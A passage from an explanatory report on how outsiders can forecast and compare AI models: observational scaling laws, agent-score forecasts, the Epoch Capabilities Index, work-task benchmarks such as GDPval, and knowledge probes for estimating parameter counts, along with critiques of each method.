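Ruan and colleagues tested the method on several kinds of task that people had thought hard to forecast, including "emergent" abilities, which seem absent in small models and appear suddenly in larger ones. They chose four of these abilities, including unscrambling words and multiplying two-digit numbers. For the arithmetic tasks, they made the test harder by fitting only models with at most a quarter of the usual compute limit and by removing GSM8K from the inputs. The sudden jumps were in fact steep but smooth curves, and the capability components predicted them with much lower error on the held-out models than training compute did. When they varied which models to hold out, three components clearly predicted better than compute in seven of eight set-ups.

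That comparison shows that benchmark scores predict better than compute when an analyst pools many model families. It doesn't show that compute predicts poorly within one carefully controlled family. Even there, though, Ruan and colleagues found that extrapolation usually needed at least five models and could still fail. With the Qwen1.5 and OPT families, it worked on one task but not on another.

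The agent results are the most relevant to closed models, but they rest on very few held-out models: GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench, and only GPT-4 on AgentBoard. In a harder AgentBench test that held out the top 20% of models, the predictions were somewhat too low.

The method can also predict what better prompting will add. Chain-of-thought prompting gets a model to write out its reasoning before it answers, and self-consistency samples several such answers and takes the most common one. The curves that Ruan and colleagues published imply these accuracies on GSM8K:

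| Llama 2-equivalent compute | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Chain of thought with self-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP | 7% | 19% | 20% |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 18% | 64% | 70% |

On these curves, chain of thought adds 12 points to the weaker model's score and 46 to the stronger model's. An outsider who used direct prompts for both would underestimate the stronger model by far more than the weaker one, and would also underestimate the gap between them.

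The best evidence against overfitting is that Ruan and colleagues published their formulas in May 2024 and committed to testing them on later models. By September they had 20 new models, including Llama 3.1 405B. The formulas extrapolated well on the emergent tasks. For direct answers to GSM8K they were "a bit off", but still more accurate than predictions based on compute.

### A forecast for 2026

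Predicting an existing model's agent score is easier than predicting the scores of models not yet built. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale and colleagues (2025) compared six ways to predict the scores of future models. Some predicted a benchmark score directly from release date or compute. Others first predicted a general measure of capability, either the first principal component or an Elo rating based on people's votes between pairs of answers. After testing the methods on past models, Pimpale and colleagues chose to predict the Elo rating from the release date and the benchmark score from that rating.

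They made two kinds of forecast for January 2026, one for agents with simple software and little tuning, and one for the best agents that developers could build.

| Benchmark | Simple agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity challenges) | 55% | 66% |

For RE-Bench, a set of research tasks in machine learning, they forecast a score of 0.73.

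The SWE-bench forecast for the best agents was roughly right but slightly too high. In November 2025 Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5, six points below the forecast. Pimpale and colleagues had expected their forecast to be too low, if anything, because their method didn't account for models that use more computation while answering. However, one company's result on one benchmark is weak evidence, and because scores can't exceed 100%, the result could not have been far above the forecast.

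Checking the 54% forecast would require a run with an agent as basic as the ones in the study, and companies rarely advertise such runs. The source of a score also matters. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026), a history of model scores since 2018, records company-reported and independent SWE-bench results as separate variants. An analyst checking a forecast should do the same and decide which variant counts before looking at the numbers.

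The forecast SWE-bench scores for a simple agent and the best agent differ by 33 points, which is more than the error in the forecast for the best agents. A predicted score given without a description of the agent omits most of what determines that score.

### Newer models and other tasks

Ruan and colleagues had the advantage of working with older models, from 2024 and earlier, and a nearly complete table of scores. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected published scores for a more recent set of 84 frontier models on 133 benchmarks, and 77% of the cells in their table were empty. Of the models whose type they could identify, 51 reason at length before answering and 31 don't.

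Their tool, BenchPress, applies the inverse logistic function to percentage scores, which spreads out scores near 0 and 100. It then predicts a missing score from the model's average, the benchmark's average and a correction based on two hidden numbers for each model and two for each benchmark. When they hid half of a model's known scores, the median error was 4.6 points. Two hidden numbers worked better than any larger set, so the finding that a few dimensions explain most scores still seems to hold now that there are reasoning models.

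An error of 4.6 points may be close to the best anyone can do with this kind of data. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that a change of harness can move a score by more than five points, and their table mixes harnesses, prompts and reasoning settings. The errors are still large enough to put models with similar scores in the wrong order. BenchPress correctly ordered 83.8% of all untied pairs of models, and 92.1% of pairs that were at least five points apart.

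A stricter test used 27 models and predicted each one's scores only from models released earlier. Given one of the new model's scores, BenchPress had a median error of 9.2 points. The error fell to 4.83 with five scores and 2.57 with ten. Much of that improvement could be an artefact, because the calculation counts the revealed scores as predictions with zero error. For a model with 21 published scores, the fewest the test allowed, revealing ten makes ten of the 21 errors zero. The median is then the smallest error among the eleven scores BenchPress actually predicted. An analyst with ten scores should therefore expect errors well above 2.57 points.

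Language models can make similar predictions, but there is reason to doubt their apparent skill. Zeng and Papailiopoulos gave GPT-5.5 the scores of five similar models and asked it to predict a missing score. Its median error was 3.5 points with the names of the models and benchmarks included, and 4.7 points without them. Part of this difference may come from leaderboard scores that GPT-5.5 memorized, which wouldn't help it predict the scores of a model released after its training.

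Researchers have also applied the idea beyond ordinary benchmarks. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (2026) uses the first principal component to study how well models will serve social scientists. *Where is Physical RSI capability from?* (2026) uses public scores to predict how much systems improve over repeated attempts at physical tasks, and how soon. It reports that the scores are informative about both, but it covers only six systems. With so few, a regression on three components and a constant would leave only two degrees of freedom, so a good fit would mean very little.

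### What the components measure

Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the first component mostly measures a model's size rather than its capabilities, because size predicts scores so strongly. He also argues that principal component analysis overfits the benchmarks it is given, because each component captures as much of the variation as it can. In his alternative, size influences capabilities, and capabilities influence scores with some measurement error. On data from a leaderboard of open models, this approach predicted scores on benchmarks left out of the fit more accurately than observational scaling laws did.

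An outsider who wants to know a frontier model's size probably can't infer it from the first component. Kearns's result that this component is a stand-in for size concerns open models from one leaderboard, and a small OLMo model matched the far larger Grok 4 on several benchmarks.

*A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) objects instead to laws that need separate coefficients for every family, arguing that they have too many coefficients and therefore fit and predict poorly. This objection has some merit for the equation for compute. With three capabilities, each family needs three slopes and three constants, which makes 126 coefficients for 21 families, and these can't be estimated from a family with a single model. The objection doesn't apply to predicting one score from others, which uses no family coefficients. This is another reason to trust the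 method more for inferring what a model can do than how it was built.

### Extrapolating past the data

The AgentBench formula has a ceiling. A model with perfect scores on all seven input benchmarks would get a predicted score of 0.62 and an equivalent compute of about 10²⁷ FLOP, and a much more capable model would get the same numbers. GPT-4 was already above 95% on two of the seven, and *From BERT to Frontier Agents* shows MMLU scores rising from 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 88.7% for GPT-4o in 2024. For a model from 2026, the published formula will mostly measure how close the model's scores on these old benchmarks are to 100%.

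Combining benchmarks gives a measure with a wider range than any single benchmark, as Ruan and colleagues argue, but the measure still has a maximum because each score is capped at 100%. Raising that maximum requires replacing the inputs with harder benchmarks and refitting the law on models that have scores on both the new inputs and the target task. Few models have both just after a hard benchmark comes out, which is usually when people most want a prediction.

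The fit can be unreliable when the target task is so hard that almost every model is guessing, because the few that do slightly better than chance then determine the whole curve. Ruan and colleagues' 95% confidence intervals were wider on a Persian question-answering task where this happened.

Some extrapolations in this field are very accurate, but they predict a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, rather than its performance on tasks. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* cites a researcher who predicted a 25-billion-parameter model's loss to within 0.2% from runs at least 300 times smaller. Outsiders lack that researcher's control over the training recipe, and *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that scaling laws for task performance have proved much noisier than those for loss.

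### Training aimed at benchmarks

Ruan and colleagues assume that no benchmark questions leaked into training. If that is false for a closed model, the error in its benchmark scores carries over into the formula's predictions. Suppose training on exercises very similar to HumanEval's raised GPT-4's score on that benchmark by ten points without making it a better agent. With the weight of 2.63 from the worked example, its predicted AgentBench score would rise by about six points and its equivalent compute by a factor of 1.8.

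This kind of training can also make the method look more reliable than it is. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* cites evidence that training on test tasks makes performance appear more predictable and confounds comparisons between older and newer models. If every developer prepares its models for the same popular tests, scores on those tests will rise and fall together, and a few components will explain most of the variation. A new model's score on another popular test will then be easy to predict, but its performance on a customer's unusual task may not be.

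An analyst can look for signs that a company has prepared for particular benchmarks by refitting the scaling law with each input benchmark left out in turn. If a prediction depends heavily on one public benchmark, she should give the prediction less weight or replace that benchmark with a private test. The check won't catch a company that has prepared for all the input benchmarks.

### Models that reason before they answer

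A more basic problem with recent models is that the usual compute estimate, six operations per parameter per training token, counts only the initial training on text. It leaves out later reinforcement learning and the computation a model uses while answering. A reasoning model may score quite differently at low and high effort, and equivalent compute would then assign two different amounts of training to one network with one training history.

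Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that they mostly studied simple prompting, and they leave using more computation at answering time to future work. Results with BenchPress suggest that predicting one score from others still works for reasoning models, as long as the scores come from comparable settings (Zeng and Papailiopoulos kept one setting per model, usually the one its developer emphasised). To predict a reasoning model's agent score, an analyst should therefore treat each effort level as a separate system and take all its input scores at that level. She shouldn't convert the result into training compute unless the reference models reason in a similar way and their full training compute is public.

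## Putting all models on one capability scale

The AgentBench formula works only for models with scores on its seven input benchmarks, and several of those are now too easy to separate the strongest systems. Models released a few years apart often have no informative test in common, because the older one fails almost everything on tests hard enough to challenge the newer one.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts models on one scale by estimating each benchmark's difficulty and each model's capability at the same time. This method is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model a single score.

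### Capability, difficulty and slope

Each model has a capability, *C*. Each benchmark has a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *α*. The expected score is

score = σ(*α* · (*C* − *D*))

where σ is the logistic curve from the previous section. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Psychologists use nearly the same equation, under the name item response theory, to compare students who sat different exams. They work with answers to individual questions, though, while Ho and colleagues use one average score per benchmark. As a result, splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight.

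A benchmark's slope determines how precisely its scores measure capability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4 on the ECI scale. A model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21. Near the middle of the curve, a five-percentage-point error in the score therefore shifts the estimated capability by about 2.5 ECI points on WeirdML and 1 on ARC-AGI. The steeper slope that makes ARC-AGI more precise there also means its scores provide little information about models far from 145.

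Ho and colleagues start with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjust them all to minimise the squared differences between predicted and actual scores. They add L2 regularization, a penalty on the squares of the parameters, with a strength of 0.1. This discourages extreme values where the data are thin, which is almost everywhere, since they had only 1,324 scores for the 6,802 possible pairings of 179 models with 38 benchmarks.

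The scores can't determine the zero or the unit of the scale. The predictions stay the same if you add the same number to every capability and difficulty, or if you double every capability and difficulty and halve every slope. Ho and colleagues fix the zero and the unit by giving one old benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The ECI instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These two models were at 1.81 and 2.65 in the original units, so one original unit equals about 24 index points.

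### Three models and two tests

Suppose the model Old has taken only an easy test, New only a hard one, and Middle both. Old and New have no test in common, but each shares one with Middle.

| | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 50% | not taken |
| Middle | 88% | 27% |
| New | not taken | 73% |

Let the easy test have difficulty 0 and slope 1. Inverting the logistic curve then gives a model that scores *p* on this test a capability of log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), using natural logarithms. Old's score of 50% therefore gives it a capability of 0, and Middle's 88% gives it a capability of about 2.

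On the hard test, the same formula gives −1 for Middle and +1 for New. If this test also has a slope of 1, its difficulty is 3, one unit above Middle's capability, and New's capability is 4. New is therefore 2 units ahead of Middle, the same as Middle's lead over Old.

But nothing in the table shows that the hard test has a slope of 1. There are four scores and five unknowns, so other slopes fit just as well:

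| Slope of hard test | Difficulty of hard test | New's capability | New's lead over Middle | Old's expected score on hard test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 12% |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 5% |
| 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 1 | 1% |

New ranks first in every row, but its lead varies by a factor of four. Regularization would make the fit return a single row, but the penalty, not the scores, would determine which one. Running Old on the hard test would help determine the size of the lead. In real data, models scored on many of the same tests provide this information, which is why Ho and colleagues drop any model with three scores or fewer.

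### What the index covers

Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and reports scores for 264 models as of September 2026. Epoch runs 13 of the benchmarks itself and takes scores for 32 from outside leaderboards. The other 14 are mostly older tests with scores from the developers. Using scores from Epoch and the leaderboards limits the distortion from companies that publish only their best results, since both report scores whether they are good or bad. It doesn't help if a company has trained its models for the tests.

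Before the fit, Epoch rescales scores to allow for guessing and for faulty questions. On a test with four options per question, guessing earns 25%, so a raw score of 70% becomes (70 − 25) / 75, or 60%. When a model has been run at several levels of reasoning effort, Epoch keeps the highest score on each benchmark. The index therefore reflects what a system can do when well equipped more than what an ordinary user sees.

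Epoch AI gave OpenAI's new flagship a score of 167 in *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026). That is 17 points above GPT-5, which came out 13 months earlier.

### How uncertain a single score is

The current fit is Bayesian, which means that it produces a range of plausible values for each model. Epoch publishes the mean and a 90% credible interval, and it now requires at least four scores between 10% and 90%, because scores near either end say little. An earlier fit, which Epoch AI used to study progress up to December 2025, shows how much the uncertainty varies:

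| Model | Released | ECI | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 114.6 to 132.7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 127.7 | 114.7 to 131.0 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 146.8 | 143.9 to 148.9 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | fixed |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154.0 | 151.5 to 158.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 152.0 | 149.0 to 157.0 |

GPT-4's interval is 18 points wide, more than the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2 is well within the uncertainty. Scores at the bottom of the scale are close to meaningless. Meta's small OPT-1.3B, for example, scored 50, with an interval from 10 to 119. GPT-5 has no interval only because Epoch uses it and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to define the scale, so the other intervals describe a model's position relative to those two.

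The intervals don't account for error from assuming that one number can describe a model's capability. Ho and colleagues found that the equation predicted scores fairly well on benchmarks with more than 40 results, with an average *R*² of 0.81. But on SWE-bench Verified, it predicted too low a score for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and too high a score for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. A principal component analysis of almost the same data found a second dimension with a similar pattern, which its author called "Claudiness". For someone choosing a system for programming, programming scores are a better guide than the single number.

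Like equivalent compute, an index score doesn't show how much compute a company used. Ho and colleagues estimated how capability rises with training compute within three Llama families, and attributed the rest of the frontier's progress to better algorithms and data. On their central estimate, the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, two models with the same score released two years apart could differ 36-fold in training compute. The estimate is very uncertain and ranges from no improvement to fiftyfold a year.

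### The acceleration of 2024

With a scale that spans several years, researchers can test whether progress has sped up. Epoch took 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025 and kept the 17 that had set a new record. It then fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint, trying 5,000 possible dates for the breakpoint. In the best fit, the breakpoint was 8 April 2024, when the frontier's rate of improvement rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points per year.

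The second rate is 1.85 times the first, with a 90% interval from 1.3 to 3.1. The interval for the date of the change runs from March 2023 to August 2024. When Epoch resampled the data 2,000 times, two lines scored better than one in 90% of the samples on one standard criterion and in about 80% on a stricter one. This is decent evidence that the slope of the index rose, but weaker evidence of a sudden change in April 2024, because Epoch did not compare the two lines with a smooth curve.

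Epoch AI later analyzed progress since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. It found that the frontier had risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that don't reason before they answer.

Ho and colleagues also tried the method as an early warning of AI systems speeding up AI research. In simulated data with moderate noise, it detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. But it also raised an alarm in 38% of simulations in which nothing had changed. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a one-in-five chance that progress has just doubled in pace. Even if the method never missed a real doubling, an alarm would raise that probability only to about 40%. (The method counts an acceleration only if the pace at least doubles. On the paper's own historical data the ratio was 1.95, so 2024 narrowly fails to qualify.)

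### Whether equal steps are equal gains

All these rates assume that a point is worth the same everywhere on the scale. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that, in theory, going from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as going from 140 to 150. The objection is that capability has no natural unit, and that the equal steps come from the logistic curve Epoch chose.

A little algebra shows the problem. Replace each capability with *K* = e^*C* and each difficulty with *Q* = e^*D*. The equation becomes

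score = *K*^*α* / (*K*^*α* + *Q*^*α*)

and it makes exactly the same predictions for every model on every benchmark. With a slope of 1 for both tests in the example above, the capabilities of Old, Middle and New were 0, 2 and 4. On the new scale they are 1, 7.4 and 54.6. Steady progress has turned into explosive growth, and no benchmark score could show which description is right.

The same trick can remove an acceleration. If an analyst scored each record-setting model by its release date, the models would stay in the same order and progress would be perfectly steady. Release date would be a poor measure of capability, but the benchmark data don't rule it out. Ruling it out requires some other argument, such as a reason to think that log-odds on test questions are the right unit.

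A second worry applies even if the logistic curve is right. Benchmark designers write tests to separate the models available at the time, so tests and models change together. Many recent tests involve mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, the areas where reasoning models improved most. If the fit makes the slopes of the newer tests too shallow, it will exaggerate the gaps between newer models. In the example, a hard test with a true slope of 2 and a fitted slope of 1 would double New's lead over Middle, which would look like an acceleration on a chart.

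Ho and colleagues also think their difficulty estimates are probably too high for the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on those benchmarks yet.

A point on the capability scale has a definite meaning, because it multiplies a model's odds of success on a given benchmark by a fixed factor. The odds, meaning the score divided by one minus the score, are e^(*α*(*C* − *D*)). Ten extra points multiply them by about 8 on ARC-AGI and by about 2.2 on WeirdML. The data could contradict this interpretation, since benchmarks that didn't follow the curve would fit badly.

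The reply also cites other measures. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compares four metrics, several of which show a clear acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models. Ho and colleagues note that the doubling time of METR's time horizons seems to have fallen from seven months to four, a ratio of 1.75. An artefact of the ECI's fit couldn't explain that change.

This reply is only partly convincing. A constant-factor increase in the odds of answering benchmark questions correctly need not mean a constant gain in capability. The metrics also lean heavily towards programming and mathematics, so they could share a bias, and Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. METR's horizons are now one of the index's 59 inputs, so future agreement between the two will be weaker evidence. Progress probably did speed up in 2024,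 at least in programming and mathematics, but the claim that it became "almost twice as fast" depends much more on the choice of scale.

The objection doesn't affect rankings, as long as the intervals are far enough apart. It also doesn't affect predictions of missing benchmark scores, because relabelling the scale doesn't change them. Epoch AI publishes a curve for each benchmark that converts an index value into an expected score, which is often more useful.

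Relabelling the scale also leaves the lags between models unchanged, because they depend only on the order of the scores. Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 145.1 on its release in November 2025. The first model to score higher was o3, released that April, so Kimi was nearly seven months behind the frontier. The true lag may be longer, because Epoch sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them more aggressively to benchmarks.

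Claims about rates of change are much less secure. "Progress doubled in speed" and "this release was a bigger jump than the last one" both depend on the sizes of steps on the scale, as does any formula that converts revenue into index points. An analyst can still use such figures if she treats the linear scale as an assumption and checks whether her conclusion holds on another reasonable scale, such as time horizons.

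### From scores to paid work

An employer can't tell from a score of 167 which jobs a system can do. Two benchmarks are meant to measure this more directly, using work that people are paid to do.

OpenAI's GDPval benchmark covers 44 occupations that consist mostly of knowledge work, with 30 tasks for each. OpenAI chose the occupations with the largest total pay in each of the nine sectors that individually contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Workers in those occupations supplied the tasks, each of which requires a finished product such as a legal brief. Experienced professionals compare the AI's work with a human professional's without knowing which is which. When OpenAI launched the benchmark in autumn 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the comparisons. In December OpenAI reported 70.9% for its own GPT-5.2.

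The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, tests AI agents on whole freelance projects in fields such as design, architecture and video production. Human graders judge whether a client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. When the index launched in October 2025, the best agent passed on 2.5% of the projects.

Two tests of "paid work", published within weeks of each other, gave top scores of nearly half on GDPval and one in forty on a set of freelance projects. These scores are too old to describe today's systems, and neither is the share of jobs that AI can do, but the gap between them is still instructive. GDPval gives the system a well-specified task with the necessary files, whereas a freelance project can involve many files, unusual formats and days of work, and one bad component can make the whole project fail.

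GDPval and the Remote Labor Index are both inputs to the ECI, so a high ECI score isn't independent evidence that a model will do well on them.

Expert grading is also expensive. Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* that GDPval's tasks cost more than $500,000 to produce. They assume five reviews per task at 109 minutes each, or about 12,000 hours of professional time in total, and exclude the time spent writing the tasks.

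Their alternative, published in July 2026, covered 43 of the same occupations for less than $1,000. One language model plays a worker with a given job and writes a request whose answer would save that worker time. A second model checks that the request is realistic and answerable, and a third judges whether a system's answer is better or worse than a reference answer from OpenAI's o3-mini.

For the same occupation, model rankings on the cheap tests and on GDPval had an average Spearman correlation of 0.67, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The cheap tests predicted GDPval scores as well as or better than general capability benchmarks in most cases, though only seven of nine results were statistically significant. This is encouraging for anyone estimating performance in a particular job from outside, but the result is modest. Wan and colleagues tested only ten models, none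 of them from the 2026 frontier. Even if all ten had GDPval scores, a correlation of 0.67 in a single occupation would barely be statistically significant by the usual standard.

A related set of tests, which Wan and colleagues built from real user requests and sorted by work activity, also gave an odd result. One model came out clearly first in 37 of these tests, and in 35 of those it was OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b. That model scores 139.6 on the ECI, about seven points below o3, which was also in the comparison. It may be better at ordinary office requests, or the judge may score its style too favorably, so an analyst should have people grade a sample of answers before relying on the ranking.

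Wan and colleagues also simulate workers doing their tasks step by step, with and without a chatbot. They estimate that current models could save at least a quarter of the time on at least half of the tasks in 47% of occupations. An older method, which asks a language model to rate tasks against a fixed list of AI abilities, gives 69%. The lower figure seems more believable because the simulation accounts for obstacles such as private data and company software that the chatbot can't reach. But a language model supplied the times for every step, and nobody has checked them against measurements of real workers.

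## Estimating size from what a model knows

The number of obscure facts a model recalls gives an outsider some evidence of its size, because a model stores facts in its parameters. Better training improves this recall less than it improves reasoning. A model can work out the answer to an algebra problem, but to recall when Eliot, a town in Maine, was founded, it must have stored the year (1810). A high score on the Epoch index doesn't reveal a model's size, because better training can make a small model reason as well as a much larger one.

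### Bits per parameter

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, turns this idea into a test. He cites two estimates of how much factual knowledge a model can hold, about 2 bits per parameter and about 3.6, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A founding year between 1500 and 2025 is one of roughly 500 possibilities, so it takes about 9 bits (2⁹ = 512). If a model holds *F* facts of *b* bits each, and a parameter stores at most *c* bits, the number of parameters *N* must satisfy

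*N* ≥ *F* · *b* / *c*

To store a billion founding years, a model would need at least 4.5 billion parameters if each parameter holds 2 bits, or 2.5 billion if each holds 3.6. These are lower bounds because the model also needs parameters for grammar and reasoning, and its training may not have used its full capacity.

The value of *c* is uncertain. *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* (Sturb and LawrenceC, 2026), a critique of the first version of Li's paper, notes that the study behind the 2-bit figure found 1.4 bits in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

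A bigger problem is that nobody can ask a model a billion questions, and Li's test has only 1,400. If each were as hard to guess as a founding year, the answers would contain about 12,600 bits, which 6,300 parameters could hold. To estimate trillions of parameters from so few answers, Li has to treat the questions as a sample of everything the model knows and calibrate on models of known size. The theory explains why recall should grow with size, but the estimates come from a fitted line, so they can be too high as well as too low.

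### Seven tiers of obscurity

Li's questions fall into seven tiers of 200. One question in the easiest tier asks for the capital of Norway, and one in the hardest asks which country contains Tadekho Hill (Canada). GPT-5 wrote most of the easy questions, but about 82% of its questions landed in the two easiest tiers however difficult Li asked it to make them. So for the harder tiers he took 557 questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and 345 from records of computer scientists. The questions about computer scientists ask for a researcher's subfield and one paper, system, institution or co-author.

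Li sorted the questions into seven tiers using six models of increasing strength, from the half-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 to Gemini 3.1 Pro. A question belongs to the third tier if the third model answers it correctly and the second doesn't, and the seventh tier holds the questions that none of the six answers correctly. Li dropped about 15% of the candidates because a smaller model got them right and a larger one got them wrong, which usually means the question is ambiguous. He also removed questions whose answers a model could derive by rule, and questions about researchers who have common names or who work in machine learning, a group that training data cover unusually well. A later automatic check for shared names and labels removed another 89 questions and left 1,311.

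A model's score is its share of correct answers in each tier, averaged over the seven tiers. Wrong answers and refusals get no points, and naming a researcher's subfield without supporting detail gets half a point. Another language model grades the answers.

In each tier, accuracy follows an S-shaped curve as models grow, and the curve for a harder tier starts to rise at a larger size. Seven staggered curves average out to something close to a straight line against the logarithm of size. Li fitted that line to 93 open-weight models from 19 developers, with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters:

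score = 0.242 + 0.159 · log₁₀(*N*)

where *N* is in billions. Each tenfold increase in size adds about 16 percentage points, and *R*² is 0.910. This is a much tighter relation than ordinary benchmarks provide. On 30 models with published MMLU scores, *R*² was 0.705 for MMLU and 0.886 for Li's test.

Li then left out each model in turn and predicted its size from the others. The median prediction was off by a factor of 1.48, and 72% of predictions were within a factor of two. The 90% prediction interval extends a factor of 3.2 in each direction, which Li concedes is wider than the uncertainty of estimates from speed and price.

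The errors for closed models are probably larger. Li excluded some open models from the fit because they refused pathologically often or because later training had degraded them. An analyst can't screen closed models this way, because she would need to know their true size to identify the outliers. Li's full results include some large errors. DeepSeek V4 Flash has 284 billion parameters but is estimated at 1.5 trillion. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion and is estimated at 2.2 trillion when it reasons before answering, but at only 181 billion when it doesn't.

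For mixture-of-experts models, the score tracks total parameters (*R*² of 0.67) better than the parameters active for each token (0.41). Sturb and LawrenceC point out that the gap is partly an artefact, because most of these models have between 10 and 40 billion active parameters, and a narrow range lowers *R*². In the first version of the paper, the typical held-out error was only 13% larger with active parameters than with total parameters. Total parameters are still the more plausible quantity to estimate, because a fact can be stored anywhere in the network, including parts that are inactive for most tokens.

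### From a score to a size

GPT-5.5 scored 82.6%. Inverting the line gives

log₁₀(*N*) = (0.826 − 0.242) / 0.159 = 3.67

so *N* is about 4,700 billion, or 4.7 trillion parameters. Dividing and multiplying by 3.2 gives a 90% interval from 1.5 to 15 trillion.

The estimate is also an extrapolation, because only a few of the calibration models have a trillion parameters or more, and none has more than 1.6 trillion. GPT-5.5 scored at least 95% in each of the first five tiers, so almost any lead it has over the open models must come from the last two. Open models' scores hardly depend on size in those two tiers. They rise by about 8 points per tenfold increase in size in the sixth tier and 2 in the seventh, compared with 30 in the fourth.

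### What refusals do to the estimate

If a model loses *d* percentage points because it declines to answer questions it could have answered, its estimated size falls by a factor of 10^(*d*/15.9). A loss of ten points cuts the estimate by a factor of about 4.3, which would lower the estimate for GPT-5.5 from 4.7 trillion parameters to 1.1 trillion without any change in the network.

Something like this seems to have happened to Anthropic's flagship models. These are the results with reasoning switched off:

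| Model | Score | Estimated parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.1% | 892 billion |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.5% | 1.3 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67.6% | 538 billion |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 236 billion |

Taken literally, the estimates imply that Opus 4.8 is about a quarter of the size of Opus 4.5. This difference looks more certain than it is because the prediction interval for Opus 4.8 ends at 753 billion parameters, below the estimate for Opus 4.5. Li attributes the fall in the estimates to more frequent refusals and treats the later figures as lower bounds.

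Li has decent evidence that refusals affect the estimates. Under a rule that subtracts two points for every wrong answer, the estimate for Opus 4.7 rises from 538 billion to 1.5 trillion parameters, while the estimate for GPT-4.1, which almost always guesses, falls from 2.2 to 1.3 trillion. An earlier pair of Anthropic models shows the effect more directly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 15% of the fifth-tier questions and scored 72.6% overall. Its successor, Sonnet 4, refused 85% and scored 51.1% overall, which would imply a model 22 times smaller. None of this proves, as Li admits, that the newer models still hold the facts they decline to state, because a model that has lost a fact gives the same reply as one that won't commit to it.

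The wording of the test makes the problem worse, because every question about a researcher ends with an instruction to say so if the model doesn't know the person. These questions make up 43% of the three hardest tiers. An analyst could ask for a best guess instead, but she would also have to rerun the open models with the new wording and refit the line. If she only wants to count refusals separately, she should start from the raw responses that Li released, because AIMS's *IKP*, an entry in a Stanford measurement database with results for 170 systems, counts refusals as wrong.

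She should also turn off web search, since an answer the system looks up about Tadekho Hill is no evidence of its size. Li's questions are now public, so future models may be trained on them, but Li says his procedure can generate a new set in a few hours.

### Sensitivity to the scoring rule

The first version of Li's paper estimated that GPT-5.5 has 9.7 trillion parameters. Its scoring method subtracted a point for each wrong answer, and the paper said a model's score in a tier could go below zero. Sturb and LawrenceC reran the code and found that it rounded negative tier scores up to zero. Small models guess wrongly on most hard questions, so the rounding raised their scores much more than those of large models. This flattened the line and inflated the estimates for high-scoring models. Sturb and LawrenceC also flagged 131 of the 1,400 questions as ambiguous or wrong, including a quarter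 of the questions about researchers.

Correcting both problems reduced the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion, with an interval from 256 billion to 8.3 trillion. Sturb and LawrenceC present the change as evidence that the method is fragile and don't claim that 1.5 trillion is right. Their corrected line fits the open models worse than the original, with an *R*² of 0.815 instead of 0.917.

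Li agreed. In a reply to Sturb and LawrenceC, he listed estimates for GPT-5.5 from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion under different scoring rules and calibration sets, and wrote that the method "cannot reliably estimate the parameter counts of closed-source models". He also said that he and his AI agents had produced the paper, code and data in about four days. His revised version, the source of the figures above, removes the penalty and many of the ambiguous questions. It also reports how the estimate for GPT-5.5 depends on the scoring rule:

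| Points lost per wrong answer | Negative tier scores rounded up to zero | *R*² on open models | Estimate for GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | makes no difference | 0.910 | 4.7 trillion |
| 0.25 | yes | 0.936 | 4.1 trillion |
| 0.5 | no | 0.905 | 2.2 trillion |
| 1 | yes | 0.934 | 4.9 trillion |
| 1 | no | 0.830 | 1.5 trillion |
| 2 | no | 0.723 | 972 billion |

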